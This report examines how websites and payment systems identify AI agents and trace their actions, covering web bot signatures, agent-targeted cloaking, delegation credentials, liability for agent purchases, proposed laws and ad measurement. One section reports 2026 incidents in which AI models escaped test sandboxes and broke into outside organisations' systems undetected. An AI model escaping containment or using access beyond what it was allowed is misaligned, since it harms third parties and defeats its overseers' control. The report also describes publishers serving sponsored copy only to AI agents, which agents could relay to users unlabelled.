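Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents by behaviour, using 720 visits to a test shop by 12 people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent. Their best classifier labelled all 600 visits in its test set correctly, but two others mistook 46 and 47 of the 360 bot visits for agent visits. Only four people supplied the human visits in the test set, so the study is even weaker evidence about false alarms than the earlier ones.

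Their proposal for combining the evidence undermines their own warning. They suggest that a service rate its confidence that a visitor is an agent from 0 to 100, with 100 for any visitor that passes the question test or presents a verified signature. A script with an agent's key would therefore score 100.

### A standard still in draft

The IETF's working group planned to submit a specification for approval by April 2026, but it adopted the draft only on 1 September, according to the document history of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

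In November 2025 the group's chairs skipped the detailed proposals because several participants wanted to define the problem first. The chairs concluded that many people in the room disagreed with the group's charter (IETF, 2025). In July 2026 the group's agenda still gave 40 minutes each to the signing draft and to a rival proposal for anonymous authentication (IETF, 2026).

Companies have started using signatures anyway. Cloudflare runs a programme that recognises signed agents by checking their requests against registered public keys.

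Singh found that at least one major signature-checking company accepted only the older form of the Signature-Agent header. Meunier and Major now require operators to send the newer form. Unless that company has updated its software since July 2026, it will reject signatures from agents that follow the current draft.

Meunier and Major write that most web requests carry no signature. That would be true even if every agent signed, because AI agents and crawlers made only 1.25% of requests to DataDome's customers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* is a better guide to adoption by agents. It found one signing agent in 30, although it relied on the companies' documentation. A website cannot infer anything from a missing signature, since people's browsers do not send one either.

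### Ads.txt with keys

Web Bot Auth resembles ads.txt, because both let one party check another's claim against a file on the domain of the company concerned.

| | ads.txt | Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes the file | The website | The agent's operator |
| What the file contains | Sellers' account numbers | Public keys |
| Who checks it | The buyer's DSP, before bidding | The website, or a company that filters its traffic |
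| What it prevents | Strangers selling ads in the website's name | Bots posing as the operator's agent |
| What still passes | A fraudster's own website, correctly listed | A harmful operator's own bot, correctly signed |
| How to withdraw an entry | Delete the line | Delete the key and wait for websites to refresh their copies |
| Who keeps the wider lists | Exchanges, in sellers.json | Anyone who wants to |

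In Meunier and Major's draft, an operator can cancel a key only by deleting it from its key file. The draft's example file lets websites keep a copy for a day, so a thief with a stolen key could go on signing requests that those websites accept for up to a day after the operator deletes it.

The more important similarity is that unrelated parties can share an identifier. Ads.txt's main weakness was dark pooling through shared account numbers. Meunier and Major advise operators not to use one key for unrelated agents, but a website cannot tell whether an operator has followed this advice.

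Companies that host other people's agents can create much the same problem without bad intent. Singh describes hosting platforms that sign all their customers' traffic themselves. If a platform signs for 500 customers and one of them floods a shop with requests, the shop sees only the platform's name, so it can either block all 500 or tolerate the flood.

Singh's alternative is a shared directory, where each customer keeps its own private key and the host publishes only the public ones. Even then, at least one widely used verification programme treats every key in a directory as belonging to a single agent. Singh recommends giving each customer a separate address, which works with existing software. (Singh runs a service of this kind.)

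Platforms probably have a stronger reason to expel abusers than ad exchanges did. Unlike the advertisers affected by dark pooling, a shop flooded with requests signed by a platform knows whom to block. If it blocks the platform, the platform's other customers will complain.

Operators can also describe their agents to websites. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a "card" that gives an agent's name, contact address, purpose and expected number of requests, and states whether a user's request triggers it. Anyone can publish a register, which is a list of links to cards. The proposal doesn't require anybody to check the cards, and it allows registers that only approved parties can read. An operator might therefore be unable to find out whether its agent is in a register that websites rely on. Sellers.json had a similar weakness,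 because exchanges could mark a seller's name as confidential.

### What happens to agents that give their names

An honest operator might still prefer not to sign, because a website that can recognise an agent can also block it, charge it or show it a different page from the one people see, a practice called cloaking. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often websites do these things to visitors that give an AI agent's name.

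Chen and colleagues took the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2026, which yielded 4,705 distinct sites they could test. They sent 18 requests for each page within a minute or two. Three claimed to come from Chrome, and the other 15 claimed other identities, including AI agents, search crawlers and Firefox. Nearly all of the 15 differed from the Chrome requests only in the user agent string. Chen and colleagues counted a refusal only if all three Chrome requests had succeeded, and counted a page as altered only if it differed from the Chrome responses by more than those responses differed from each other.

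| Name given | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (the third request, as a check) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User, which fetches pages for Claude's users | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler | 26.2% | 4.3% |

Of the refusals aimed at AI names, 98.6% recurred four to five days later. About 4% of the refusals were demands for payment. On a smaller set of sites, 61% of the refusals disappeared when the same software identified itself as Chrome, so an operator who cares only about access does better by misidentifying its software.

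However, sites were mostly refusing visitors that could not prove who they were. Chen and colleagues also used Googlebot's name without proof, and 21.6% of sites refused them. They then asked Anthropic's real fetcher, which connects from addresses that Anthropic publishes, to retrieve 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. The fetcher retrieved 77% of the pages and declined to fetch another 14%, for example because of a site's robots.txt file (public instructions telling bots which pages to avoid). Sites blocked only 2%.

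If those shares hold generally, 177 of every 1,000 popular sites would refuse a request that claims to come from Claude-User without proof, but only about four would block the real Claude-User. Chen and colleagues conclude that signatures would help, because they would let any operator prove its identity without owning a block of internet addresses.

This evidence for signing is indirect. The researchers tested addresses rather than signatures, and only for one well-known company's fetcher. Websites may have admitted it because they already trusted Anthropic, and a signature would not earn an unfamiliar operator that trust. The table also suggests that a small operator with an unfamiliar name has less to gain from signing, because only 5.7% of sites refused the unknown bot.

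Altered pages were rarer, and most of the alterations also affected the unknown bot. Only four sites addressed AI systems in text that browsers did not receive. One, a major news publisher, served AI agents a page containing a bank's sponsored copy, which people and Googlebot did not get. An agent that summarised the page could pass the bank's message to a user who had no way of knowing it was an ad.

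Signing could make this kind of targeting easier. If a site shows special pages to any visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User, a researcher can discover them by using that name, as happened here. If the site shows them only to visitors with a valid signature, outsiders cannot imitate the agent to check. The agent's operator could still check by also fetching the same page under a browser's name and comparing the two copies, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

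Some honest bots need to be anonymous to do their job. At the November 2025 meeting, Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, the US product-testing organisation, that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could show it better prices than everyone else gets.

### Who decides which operators get in

Critics of signing fear that it will let a few companies control which agents can use the web. The working group's founders shared this worry, and their *DRAFT Charter* said the design "should not introduce any new 'choke points'" around bots' identity. The approved charter, published as the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, is milder and says the group should take care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks".

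At the November meeting, Gillmor argued that if signing doesn't end the contest between bots and detectors, it will mainly give well-resourced companies a fast lane. Alissa Cooper expected commercial operators to be fine and wanted the group to focus on independent ones with fewer resources. She also called identity a poor proxy for good behaviour. Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare, who had presented the case for the group at its founding session, accepted that bots could become centralised as the established ones built up reputations.

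Supporters can reply that the scheme needs no central register. A shop that has never heard of operator.example can fetch that operator's key directly, and the operator needs only a domain and a file. This is cheaper than the present arrangement, in which an operator may have to buy its own internet addresses to be recognized.

The reply is correct about checking keys, but a shop that has verified an unfamiliar operator still has to decide whether to let its agent in. Many websites leave that decision to the companies that filter their traffic. In the cloaking study, Cloudflare and Akamai handled traffic for 49% of the sites and accounted for 75% of the refusals. When sites refused agents that fetch pages for users, 88% of the refusals came from sites whose robots.txt files did not forbid those agents, so operators could not have learned the rule there.

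The charter leaves reputation out of the group's work, so each filtering company will keep its own list of trusted operators. Singh says hand-picked lists can cover tens of agents, but not hundreds of thousands of small operators. Cloudflare already runs programmes that recognise approved bots, and it employs one of the signing draft's two authors. An open standard does not stop such a company from becoming a gatekeeper, but it should make it easier for websites to switch to a competitor that checks the same signatures.

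*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes the rival design on the July agenda. An organisation called an anchor vets each bot, for instance by confirming that a registered company runs it, and issues it a credential. The website learns which anchor approved the bot but not which bot it is. It can limit how many requests each bot makes, but cannot single out a particular bot to block it or show it special pages.

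This protects a small operator from discrimination by websites, but the anchors now decide who gets a credential. Rescorla and Barnes suggest having several anchors with published policies, but few enough that bots do not need a new credential for every site. They expect that a large traffic-filtering company might run its own anchor.

Their design also gives up much of what a shop would need to hold an operator responsible. They acknowledge that it does not support blocklists or audits of a bot's behaviour. The anchor knows which bots it approved but cannot link a particular visit to any of them. If one of those bots ordered ten pairs of shoes instead of one, the shop and the anchor could not tell from the credential whose bot it was, even by comparing records.

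## 2025–2026: tracing an agent's action to someone who answers for it

A shop can tell from a request's signature which operator's key signed the mistaken order for ten pairs of running shoes, but not who caused the mistake or who should pay to correct it. Answering those questions requires tracing the order back through several parties, each holding a different part of the record.

### Who holds which record

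| Link | What it is | Who has a record | Where the trail can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | One run of the agent for one user, much like a single chat session | The operator, in its transcript | The shop cannot tell this run from the operator's other runs |
| Operator | The company or person running the agent | The shop, if the agent signs its requests or uses published addresses | The agent runs unsigned on a home computer |
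| User | The person who gave the instruction | The operator, in its account records, and the bank that issued the card | The user gave the operator false details |
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | The developer, if the operator sends it each request | The operator runs a downloaded copy of the model |

The transcript matters most in a dispute over the shoes, because it would show whether the user typed "10" or text on the review site led the model to order more. The shop cannot see the transcript. When one company both develops the model and runs the agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, that company holds most of the evidence and may also be at fault.

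Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving each run of an AI system an ID that outsiders could use to refer to it. The ID would have two parts, one for the system and one for the run, and could link to the operator's name, the system's documentation and a record of past incidents. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which an investigator can use to find that aircraft's maintenance history. An earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), had suggested that identifiers could connect an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer.

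In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent starts several sub-agents at different companies, and each sub-agent gives the telephone service an ID linked to the ID of the agent that created it. When a victim complains, the police find the call in the telephone company's records, obtain a warrant for the operators' logs, and follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could probably do this without IDs by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs would mainly save time. A scammer could also choose operators that issue no IDs, unless the telephone service refused to serve agents without one.

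An agent's ID can be unreliable because someone altered it in transit, forged it in an operator's name, or attached a genuine one to the wrong agent. Encrypted connections and signatures protect against the first two. Preventing the third requires a cryptographic link between the ID and what that particular run of the agent sends. Even a reliable ID identifies only the run and its user, not what the user allowed the agent to do.

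### One purchase with a delegation credential

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, designed a credential for that purpose. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let people sign in to one service with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. Applied to the shoes, it would work like this:

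1. **Issue.** The user signs in to an identity provider, such as Google, and registers the agent there. One token describes the user and another describes the agent. The user then signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to both.
2. **Limits.** The delegation token allows one pair of running shoes, for at most $100, from shop.example, before midnight.
3. **Presentation.** The agent shows the tokens at checkout. The shop checks that they are genuine and current, and compares the order with the limits. Ten pairs at $95 come to $950, so the order fails on both quantity and price.
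4. **Logging.** The token can include a web address where the shop records what the agent did. The shop also keeps the token with the order.
5. **Revocation.** If the user cancels the token, the shop can find out by checking another address given in it.

Software can enforce the price limit because $950 is more than $100, but it could not reliably enforce "something comfortable that isn't too expensive". South and colleagues therefore suggest that a language model translate the user's words into precise rules, which the user then approves.

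The weak point is translating the user's instructions into rules. A model might turn "running shoes, under $100 a pair" into a rule that allows any number of pairs, and users who face many approval requests tend to stop reading them. South and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A user who approved such a rule without reading it would have signed valid proof of permission for an order they never wanted.

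Cancelling is also difficult because the order may already be in a queue when the user changes their mind. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that revocation should stop pending actions as well as invalidate the credential, and that users should be able to dismiss an agent without closing the account it was using. It also recommends a separate confirmation for risky steps, such as irreversible money transfers.

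The identity provider sees which services the agent visits and could use this to build a profile of the user. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes another design, in which the user issues the credential directly to the agent, with a start time, an end time and a way to revoke it early. South and colleagues accept that such credentials protect privacy better, but they think companies will find the existing sign-in systems easier to adopt.

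### Agents that pass work to other agents

A shopping agent might ask a second agent to compare prices, and that agent might ask a third to pay. In *AI Identity* (2026), a review of about 80 sources, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung found that OAuth handles the first step well, but no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised an action at the third or fourth step.

The accepted principle is that each step may narrow the permission but never widen it. If the user allows $100, the shopping agent can pass on permission to spend $95, but not $150. Otsuka and colleagues say this is hard to enforce because no widely used token format carries the whole chain of permissions, and because services describe permissions in different terms. A shop that receives "footwear, standard tier" from one agent and "running shoes under $100" from another cannot automatically tell which permission is narrower.

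Checking each order separately is not enough either. Ten orders, each for one $95 pair, would all pass a limit of $100 per order. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system, Bounded Agents, that keeps a history and a budget for the session so that it can reject prohibited combinations. Even if the user sets a total limit of $100, two agents that check it at the same moment may both find $100 available and spend $190 between them. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the money as part of the check, so that the second agent would find only $5 left.

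The ad industry's supply-chain object is a partial precedent, but it relies on self-reported records, and a chain of agents would too unless each party signed its own step. Many businesses are not close to doing this. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared access keys. If two agents use the same key, no one can tell from a log of its use which of them acted.

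### Card payments and who bears the loss

Payments are the most promising place to start, because a card purchase already connects a known cardholder, a bank and a shop through contracts, and the bank can reverse it. Several companies have added checks for agents:

| Scheme | What it checks or records |
|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | That the agent is one the shop can authenticate |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | That the agent is registered; it pays with a substitute card number tied to that agent |
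| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | That the user signed an authorisation for this particular transaction |
| Experian's Agent Trust | That a verified person, that person's device and the agent belong together |

Google's protocol comes closest to settling the dispute over the shoes. According to *Provable Authority*, the protocol ties the signed authorisation to the contents of the transaction and returns a receipt, so an authorisation for one pair would not cover an order for ten. Researchers have proposed an addition that makes each authorisation usable only once, because several simultaneous requests could otherwise reuse it.

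Experian's check establishes whom an agent represents, which doesn't change if the agent is hijacked. In October 2026 the company therefore added DataDome to monitor what the agent does during a visit. Rijo (2026), in *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring*, notes that the announcement named no price, launch customer or technical specification. DataDome's speed and volume figures are unaudited and don't measure how often its judgements are right.

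Proving that an agent is genuine does not determine who pays for its mistakes. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, so ordinary card rules presumably apply. US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. Under the card networks' rules, the shop generally bears the loss from a fraudulent online purchase unless the bank authenticated the buyer. But federal law counts a use as unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and a user who sends an agent shopping has given it some authority.

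The table extends those rules to the shoes. It is a prediction, and a court might disagree.

| What happened | What the credential shows | Who would probably lose the money |
|---|---|---|
| A thief's agent used a stolen card | No permission from the cardholder | The shop, or the bank if it authenticated the buyer |
| The user allowed one pair and the agent ordered ten | Permission for one pair | The shop, because it could have refused the order |
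| The software turned "one" into "ten", and the user approved it without reading | Permission for ten pairs | The user, unless the operator pays |
| The user typed "10" by mistake | Permission for ten pairs | The user, if the shop won't take the shoes back |

The last two cases look identical to the shop and the bank. Only the operator's transcript shows which one happened, so a payment credential protects shops better than it protects users from their own agents.

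Payments still have a large advantage over advertising. The nine unwanted pairs cost $855, and the dispute concerns one order between named parties. At $7 per thousand views, $855 would buy about 122,000 ad views. Advertisers in the PwC study appeared on an average of 40,524 websites each, so the same loss might amount to three fake views per site. No site would gain enough to be worth pursuing, and intermediaries would have kept part of the money.

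Concentrated losses also give the party doing the checking more reason to be accurate. A shop may lose money if it accepts a bad order and loses a sale if it rejects a good one, whereas a verification company that charges per ad loses nothing directly from either error. To keep this advantage, shops that hand the decision to Experian or a similar service would need a contract that makes the service share the loss.

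### AI models that entered outside companies' systems

Events in 2026 tested how well people could trace an agent's action without such credentials. In July, the "attacker" of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, turned out to be OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test, according to SC Media UK's *Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three in which a model had entered an outside organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, had found all three by the next day and told the organisations on 27 July. None had detected the intrusion, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic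 says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026).

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case that the first search had missed. By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). The same outside partner had built all four tests. In its September assessment, Anthropic explained that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access.

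Other companies had similar incidents. In August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed one, and in September *The Indian Express* reported that Google had confirmed intrusions by Gemini into three companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported from its own testing of Claude, in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

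In the first three Anthropic cases, Anthropic ran the models and found the intrusions itself, and its transcripts established responsibility. The logs of the affected organisations might have shown a visitor, but an ID on the visitor's requests would have helped only if somebody had noticed those requests. Methbot's investigators had to search drives and follow bank transfers because the operators were hiding. Anthropic had the evidence in its own files, but it started looking only after another company's disclosure and took about three months to find the earliest case. An operator with less to gain from disclosing intrusions might never look for them.

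Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests and notified the organisations. It also signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation lasting an initial eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. This resembles the access Tuzhilin had at Google under the Lane's Gifts settlement, and it reduces the problem of a company judging itself from records that nobody else can see.

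Anthropic was quoted as saying, "We are approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone". The statement covers repairs but not what Anthropic or its testing partner might owe the organisations. Anthropic had also accepted these consequences without the organisations or an authority imposing them.

### Official standards and proposed laws

The Hugging Face incident helped bring agents' identity before the US Congress. Three bills from 2026 bear on it directly:

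| Bill | What it would require | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | A federal registry of trusted agents, and independent bodies to vet the companies that supply them | A draft in June; introduced by early September, according to Axios |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Bots must disclose their identity and purpose to websites | In a House committee since 23 July, with no further action listed by 23 September |
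| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal standards for listing an organisation's agents and keeping tamper-proof logs of their actions | Introduced in September |

The first proposal, from Senator Mark Warner, would also require agents to act in their users' interests, as a fiduciary must (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). Of the three, it comes closest to registering operators.

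The proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would ban undisclosed bots that are likely to burden a website's technical or commercial operation. It would separately ban intentionally making a bot look human for use with generative AI, whether or not the bot burdens the site (Brown, 2026, *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*). The Federal Trade Commission could impose civil penalties (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Lee's bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots*). The bill would make agents declare what they are, but a shop would still not learn what the user had authorised.

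*US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act concerns agents inside government and corporate networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) lists Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox among the bill's supporters. Both sell network security, so they could gain customers from it. Better logs would still help an outsider who was harmed, if a court or regulator could obtain them.

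NIST had already published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. It covers topics including authentication, permissions and evidence that prevents someone from later denying an action. Otsuka and colleagues found no implementation guidance in it. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also launched a related standards initiative in February.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but this disclosure does not reveal whose AI it is. China requires providers of public generative AI services to file them with the regulator, which creates an official record of each service but not of each run. Singapore's cybersecurity agency advises organisations to keep a register of trusted agents and give those agents short-lived credentials. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible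 for building the credential systems and the organisations that deploy agents responsible for managing them. It also recommends that agents be unable to transfer their credentials.

### Open models, borrowed credentials and blame

Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose files are free to download, without a company to issue IDs or keep logs. Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service for such users, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates, but a free ID would show little about its holder. A credential that the user signs and a bank backs works better, because the bank can vouch for the customer no matter who runs the software. Open models are therefore a more serious problem for tracing agents through their operators than for tracing purchases through payments.

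Otsuka and colleagues argue that strict credential requirements exclude hobbyists and small organisations along with the untrustworthy, and that those excluded switch to channels nobody monitors.

People can steal, lend or rent credentials. Software makes this worse, because hundreds of copies of an agent can present the same credential at once. A hijacked agent can also keep using its own valid credential. Chan and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on IDs could lead to false accusations against innocent users, and say that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. Tight limits on what a credential authorises contain the damage better than detection does. A stolen credential for a single purchase of up to $100 is worth at most $100 to the thief, while one that lets an agent act on an account indefinitely could give the thief everything in it.

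Identification also threatens legitimate anonymity, both for price checkers such as the Consumer Reports bot and, Brown adds, for journalists who investigate websites without alerting them. A log of everything an agent does would be useful to thieves and to governments that want to identify its user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that attackers could use leaked logs to pick out high-value targets. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend IDs mainly for actions with large effects, such as big payments or contacting people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. Under that rule, a shop could ask for a credential at checkout and leave its product pages open to any visitor.

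The remaining objection is that these systems may move blame onto users. South and colleagues see verifiable permission as an improvement on apparent authority, the legal doctrine under which people answer for what their agent reasonably appeared authorised to do. But the clearer the user's signature, the easier it is for an operator to argue that the user agreed. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could also apply to users, since it covers anyone who directs a bot or causes its deployment.

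A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that it was not liable. That chatbot spoke for the airline, whereas a shopping agent acts for the customer. A user whose agent misread "one" as "ten" would have to show that the operator's software had made the mistake, which would require the operator's full record of what the model had read and done.

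## 2025–2026: deciding whether an agent's visit counts

Before ordering ten pairs of shoes, the agent loaded a page with a sock brand's ad. If that view counts, the brand owes about 0.7 cents for it. The industry standard excludes automated traffic because a bot that loads an ad has never been a possible customer, but this agent was buying for a customer and had a card to pay with.

A counted view used to mean both that a person could have seen the ad and that the ad could have affected a sale. With an agent, the second can be true without the first. An agent might read an ad for socks and mention them to the user, or add a pair to the order, while the user is cooking dinner and never sees the ad. A brand that pays to reach people gets nothing from that view, but one that pays to influence purchases may get something.

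### "Agentic validity"

In its July 2026 guidance, the Media Rating Council (MRC) calls this problem "agentic validity" and lists it as a grey area of invalid traffic. Measurers would have to identify the cases where a human was involved when an ad reached an agent, but the guidance does not explain how much involvement is enough. Someone watching an agent scroll through a page in their own browser could notice the sock ad, while someone who gave the task to a cloud agent and closed the laptop could not. A website cannot reliably distinguish the two, because a browser can report that a tab is in front but not whether anyone is watching it.

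Until new rules arrive, auditors apply seven existing MRC rulebooks to measurers' use of AI. The guidance suggests that customers ask, among other things, what a measurer treats as "truth" when it develops a model. This is useful to ask about agents because a company that trains a detector on examples labelled "person" and "bot" has to give shopping agents one of those labels, and the detector will then repeat that choice on every campaign.

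In July the MRC expected to finish its AI standards in phases during 2026 and early 2027. On 10 November it announced that it would instead publish a first set of drafts for comment in the first quarter of 2027 and a second by mid-2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*). It did not explain the delay. The drafts will cover invalid traffic and ads inside chatbots, which the July document had not mentioned by name. Since the MRC still has to revise the drafts after the comments, measurers will probably work without a rule on agents for much of 2027.

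### Labels that depend on candour

Verification companies have to put agents somewhere in the meantime. DoubleVerify's *Swat That Bot?* (2025) describes a tool that sorts AI activity by whether the software announces itself. Declared activity goes into general invalid traffic (GIVT), the category for routine checks, and undeclared activity goes into sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT). Integral Ad Science also reports declared agents as GIVT, according to Digiday's *When bots look like buyers*, and distinguishes them from fraud. The sock ad would fare like this if the advertiser pays only for views that pass both kinds of filter:

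| Who loads the page | Label | Does the sock brand pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Valid | Yes |
| A cloud agent that gives its name | GIVT | No |
| An agent in the user's own browser, detected | SIVT | No |
| The same agent, undetected | Valid | Yes |

The customer and the shoes are the same in every row. In the third row, an agent acting for its owner is put in the same category as malware on a hijacked computer. The website earns money from an agent's view only in the fourth row, where the agent is mistaken for a person.

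DoubleVerify also reported that AI bots made up to 15% of all clicks in campaigns without protection, and that in some tests a click was ten times more likely to come from an AI bot than from a human. These figures are consistent if the second means that a bot's view was ten times as likely to lead to a click. For example, if bots account for 17 of every 1,000 views and click on 5% of the ads they load, while people click on 0.5%, bots make about 15% of the clicks. Read literally, the second figure would mean that bots made 91% of clicks, and the two figures would have to describe very different traffic. DoubleVerify also found that these bots had little effect on impressions, which favours the first reading, although 15% is the highest figure it found and not an average.

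Most of this software collects pages and never buys anything. To test a shopping agent, a DoubleVerify researcher asked Perplexity's Comet browser to find and buy a pistachio-scented body lotion. Comet produced dozens of "clicking" and "searching" interactions. Many of these must have been ordinary steps in using a shop, and DoubleVerify did not report how many landed on ads. The test therefore shows that one errand by an agent can inflate a count of clicks, but not that an agent would follow the sock ad. DoubleVerify thought that Comet's activity, unlike a scraper's, might have business value because it can end in a purchase, but its labels do not take this into account.

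### Salon's lost advertiser

In the autumn of 2025, a mid-sized buyer stopped all its spending on the website Salon after Integral Ad Science raised its alert about invalid traffic. Justin Wohl, the consultant who blamed a spike in AI agents, told Digiday that the buyer could have declined to pay for just the agents' views, because "there's plenty of humans in there".

Suppose the buyer buys 100,000 views a month and agents account for 5% of them. If the filter removes those 5,000 views from the bill, the website loses about $26. If the buyer leaves, the website also loses the other 95,000 views, which came from people and are worth about $485, unless someone else buys the space. That additional loss is about 19 times the first.

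At the time, neither Integral Ad Science nor DoubleVerify separated agents from the rest of GIVT in its reports, so the buyer could not tell from those reports whether people's AI assistants or scrapers had caused a rise. DoubleVerify's newer tool does separate agents out. The MRC's July guidance lists this kind of harm as another grey area, which it calls "publisher collateral damage".

The explanation for the Salon spike rests on Wohl's account, and other websites may not have had the same experience. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for many websites, had looked for such traffic and not found enough to worry about. Agents have become more common since then, but people's agents are still a small part of AI traffic. In Cloudflare's figures from mid-2026, about 52% of AI crawlers' requests were for training models, and only about 2.6% were to fetch a page because somebody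 had just asked for it. A surge in "AI" traffic in a website's report is probably mainly crawlers.

### Advice to websites

Websites can avoid some of these disputes by deciding which agents reach their ads. In May 2026 the IAB Tech Lab published draft guidance on managing bots and invited comments until late June. According to PPC Land (2026), it sets out the options from open access to strict blocking, with the costs of each. It does not recommend which bots to let in. Asked whether it should, Hillary Slattery, who runs the Tech Lab's programmatic advertising work, answered "Hell no" in AdExchanger's *How Much Are Bots Costing You?*

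Slattery warned against blocking every bot. Buyers use crawlers to read ads.txt files, and a website that blocks them eventually loses its advertisers, who can no longer check its sellers. She also suggested giving bots a plain-text copy of each page, which costs less to deliver than the full version.

IAB Australia was more willing to give verdicts. On 28 July 2026 it released a guide that divides automated visitors into five types, described by PPC Land:

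| Type of visitor | Example | Advice to publishers | Advice to brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search indexers | Googlebot | Allow | Allow |
| Crawlers that train AI models | GPTBot | Block, or require a licence | Share product facts but not premium material |
| Live agents acting on a request | ChatGPT-User | Allow with conditions, and restrict on pages that carry ads | Allow on product and information pages |
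| Advertising and site maintenance | AdsBot-Google | Allow once verified | Allow once verified |
| Unknown or unverified | A scraper using another bot's name | Challenge or block | Challenge or block |

The advice on live agents avoids the question of agentic validity in practice, since an agent that never loads an ad creates no impression to classify. Cloudflare has made a similar choice for many small websites. From 15 September 2026, its default settings for new domains and sites on its free plan block agents and training crawlers on pages with ads.

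Some websites lose more than they gain by turning agents away. The review site in the shoe example earned a 5% commission on a $95 pair because the agent followed its link to the shop. That $4.75 is as much as the site would earn from more than 900 ad views. If it had turned the agent away to avoid a dispute over half a cent, it would have lost the commission too. Chen and colleagues also found that refusals changed what agents told their users on most of the affected pages, so a shop or reviewer that blocks agents may be left out of the answer.

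Blocking may also reduce human traffic. PPC Land (2026) cites research estimating that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost between 7% and 23% of their weekly traffic, a loss that appeared in data on human browsing. The lower figure comes from the updated research. The research covers crawlers in general, so it does not show what happens to a site that restricts only live agents.

Websites also can't rely on agents to follow robots.txt. Google says in its documentation that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file because a person requested the page, and OpenAI says in its own that the file may not apply to ChatGPT-User. Anthropic says Claude-User will obey it. A website that wants to enforce a restriction has to do so at the network level, where an agent running in its user's own browser looks like any other reader.

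### Ads written for agents

Time magazine began selling ads aimed at AI agents on the same day that IAB Australia advised publishers to keep live agents away from ads. The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026) describes Time's ads as facts verified by the brand and labelled as sponsored. Time puts them in the machine-readable versions of its pages, which it serves to the roughly 70 AI agents it admits. The first buyers were Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute.

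In early August, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach fetched an ordinary page from Time and found that AI crawlers received a stripped-down text copy with ads that human visitors do not see (Schmalbach, 2026, *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*). The Tech Lab recommends much the same kind of copy to save money. In June, Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, had already described the bot-readable site as a source of revenue, according to *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue* (Ponsford, 2026).

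This arrangement removes the question of whether an agent's view is valid. Ally Bank knowingly pays for software to read its ad, so nobody has passed off a bot as a person. The possible victim is now the agent's user. Time labels the text as sponsored, but the agent may omit the label from its summary, and the user would then take the bank's claim for Time's reporting. Perplexity, which licenses Time's articles, called the ads deceptive. Time may be the major news publisher on whose site Chen and colleagues found a bank's sponsored copy that ordinary readers did not receive.

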